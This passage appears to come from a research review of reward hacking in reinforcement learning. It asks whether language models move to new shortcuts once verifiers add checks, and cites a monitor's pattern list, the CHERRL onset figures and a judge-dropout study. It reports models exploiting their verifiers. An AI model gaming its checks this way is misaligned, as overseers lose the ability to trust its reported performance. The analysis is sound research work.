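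Whether the remaining gap moved is much less certain, because none of the experiments was designed to test this. Researchers would have to look for new kinds of fault after adding the check, using a measure that played no part in training. The monitor's growing pattern list comes closest to such a test. If the reviewing agent kept finding new shortcuts in every round, that would be direct evidence that the model was moving from one to the next, whereas if it stopped finding them, the gap would probably be closing. The Qwen Team argues that verifiers must keep changing along with the model, but it doesn't report how many patterns it added in each round.

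An experiment that stops early can miss exploitation, and an extra check that seems to prevent it may only have delayed it. In CHERRL, exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, and in the dropout study, performance under the stronger judge improved for 240 steps before declining. None of these experiments trained a model on tests, static analysis and a model judge together, so the effect of training against a typical composite verifier is still an open question.
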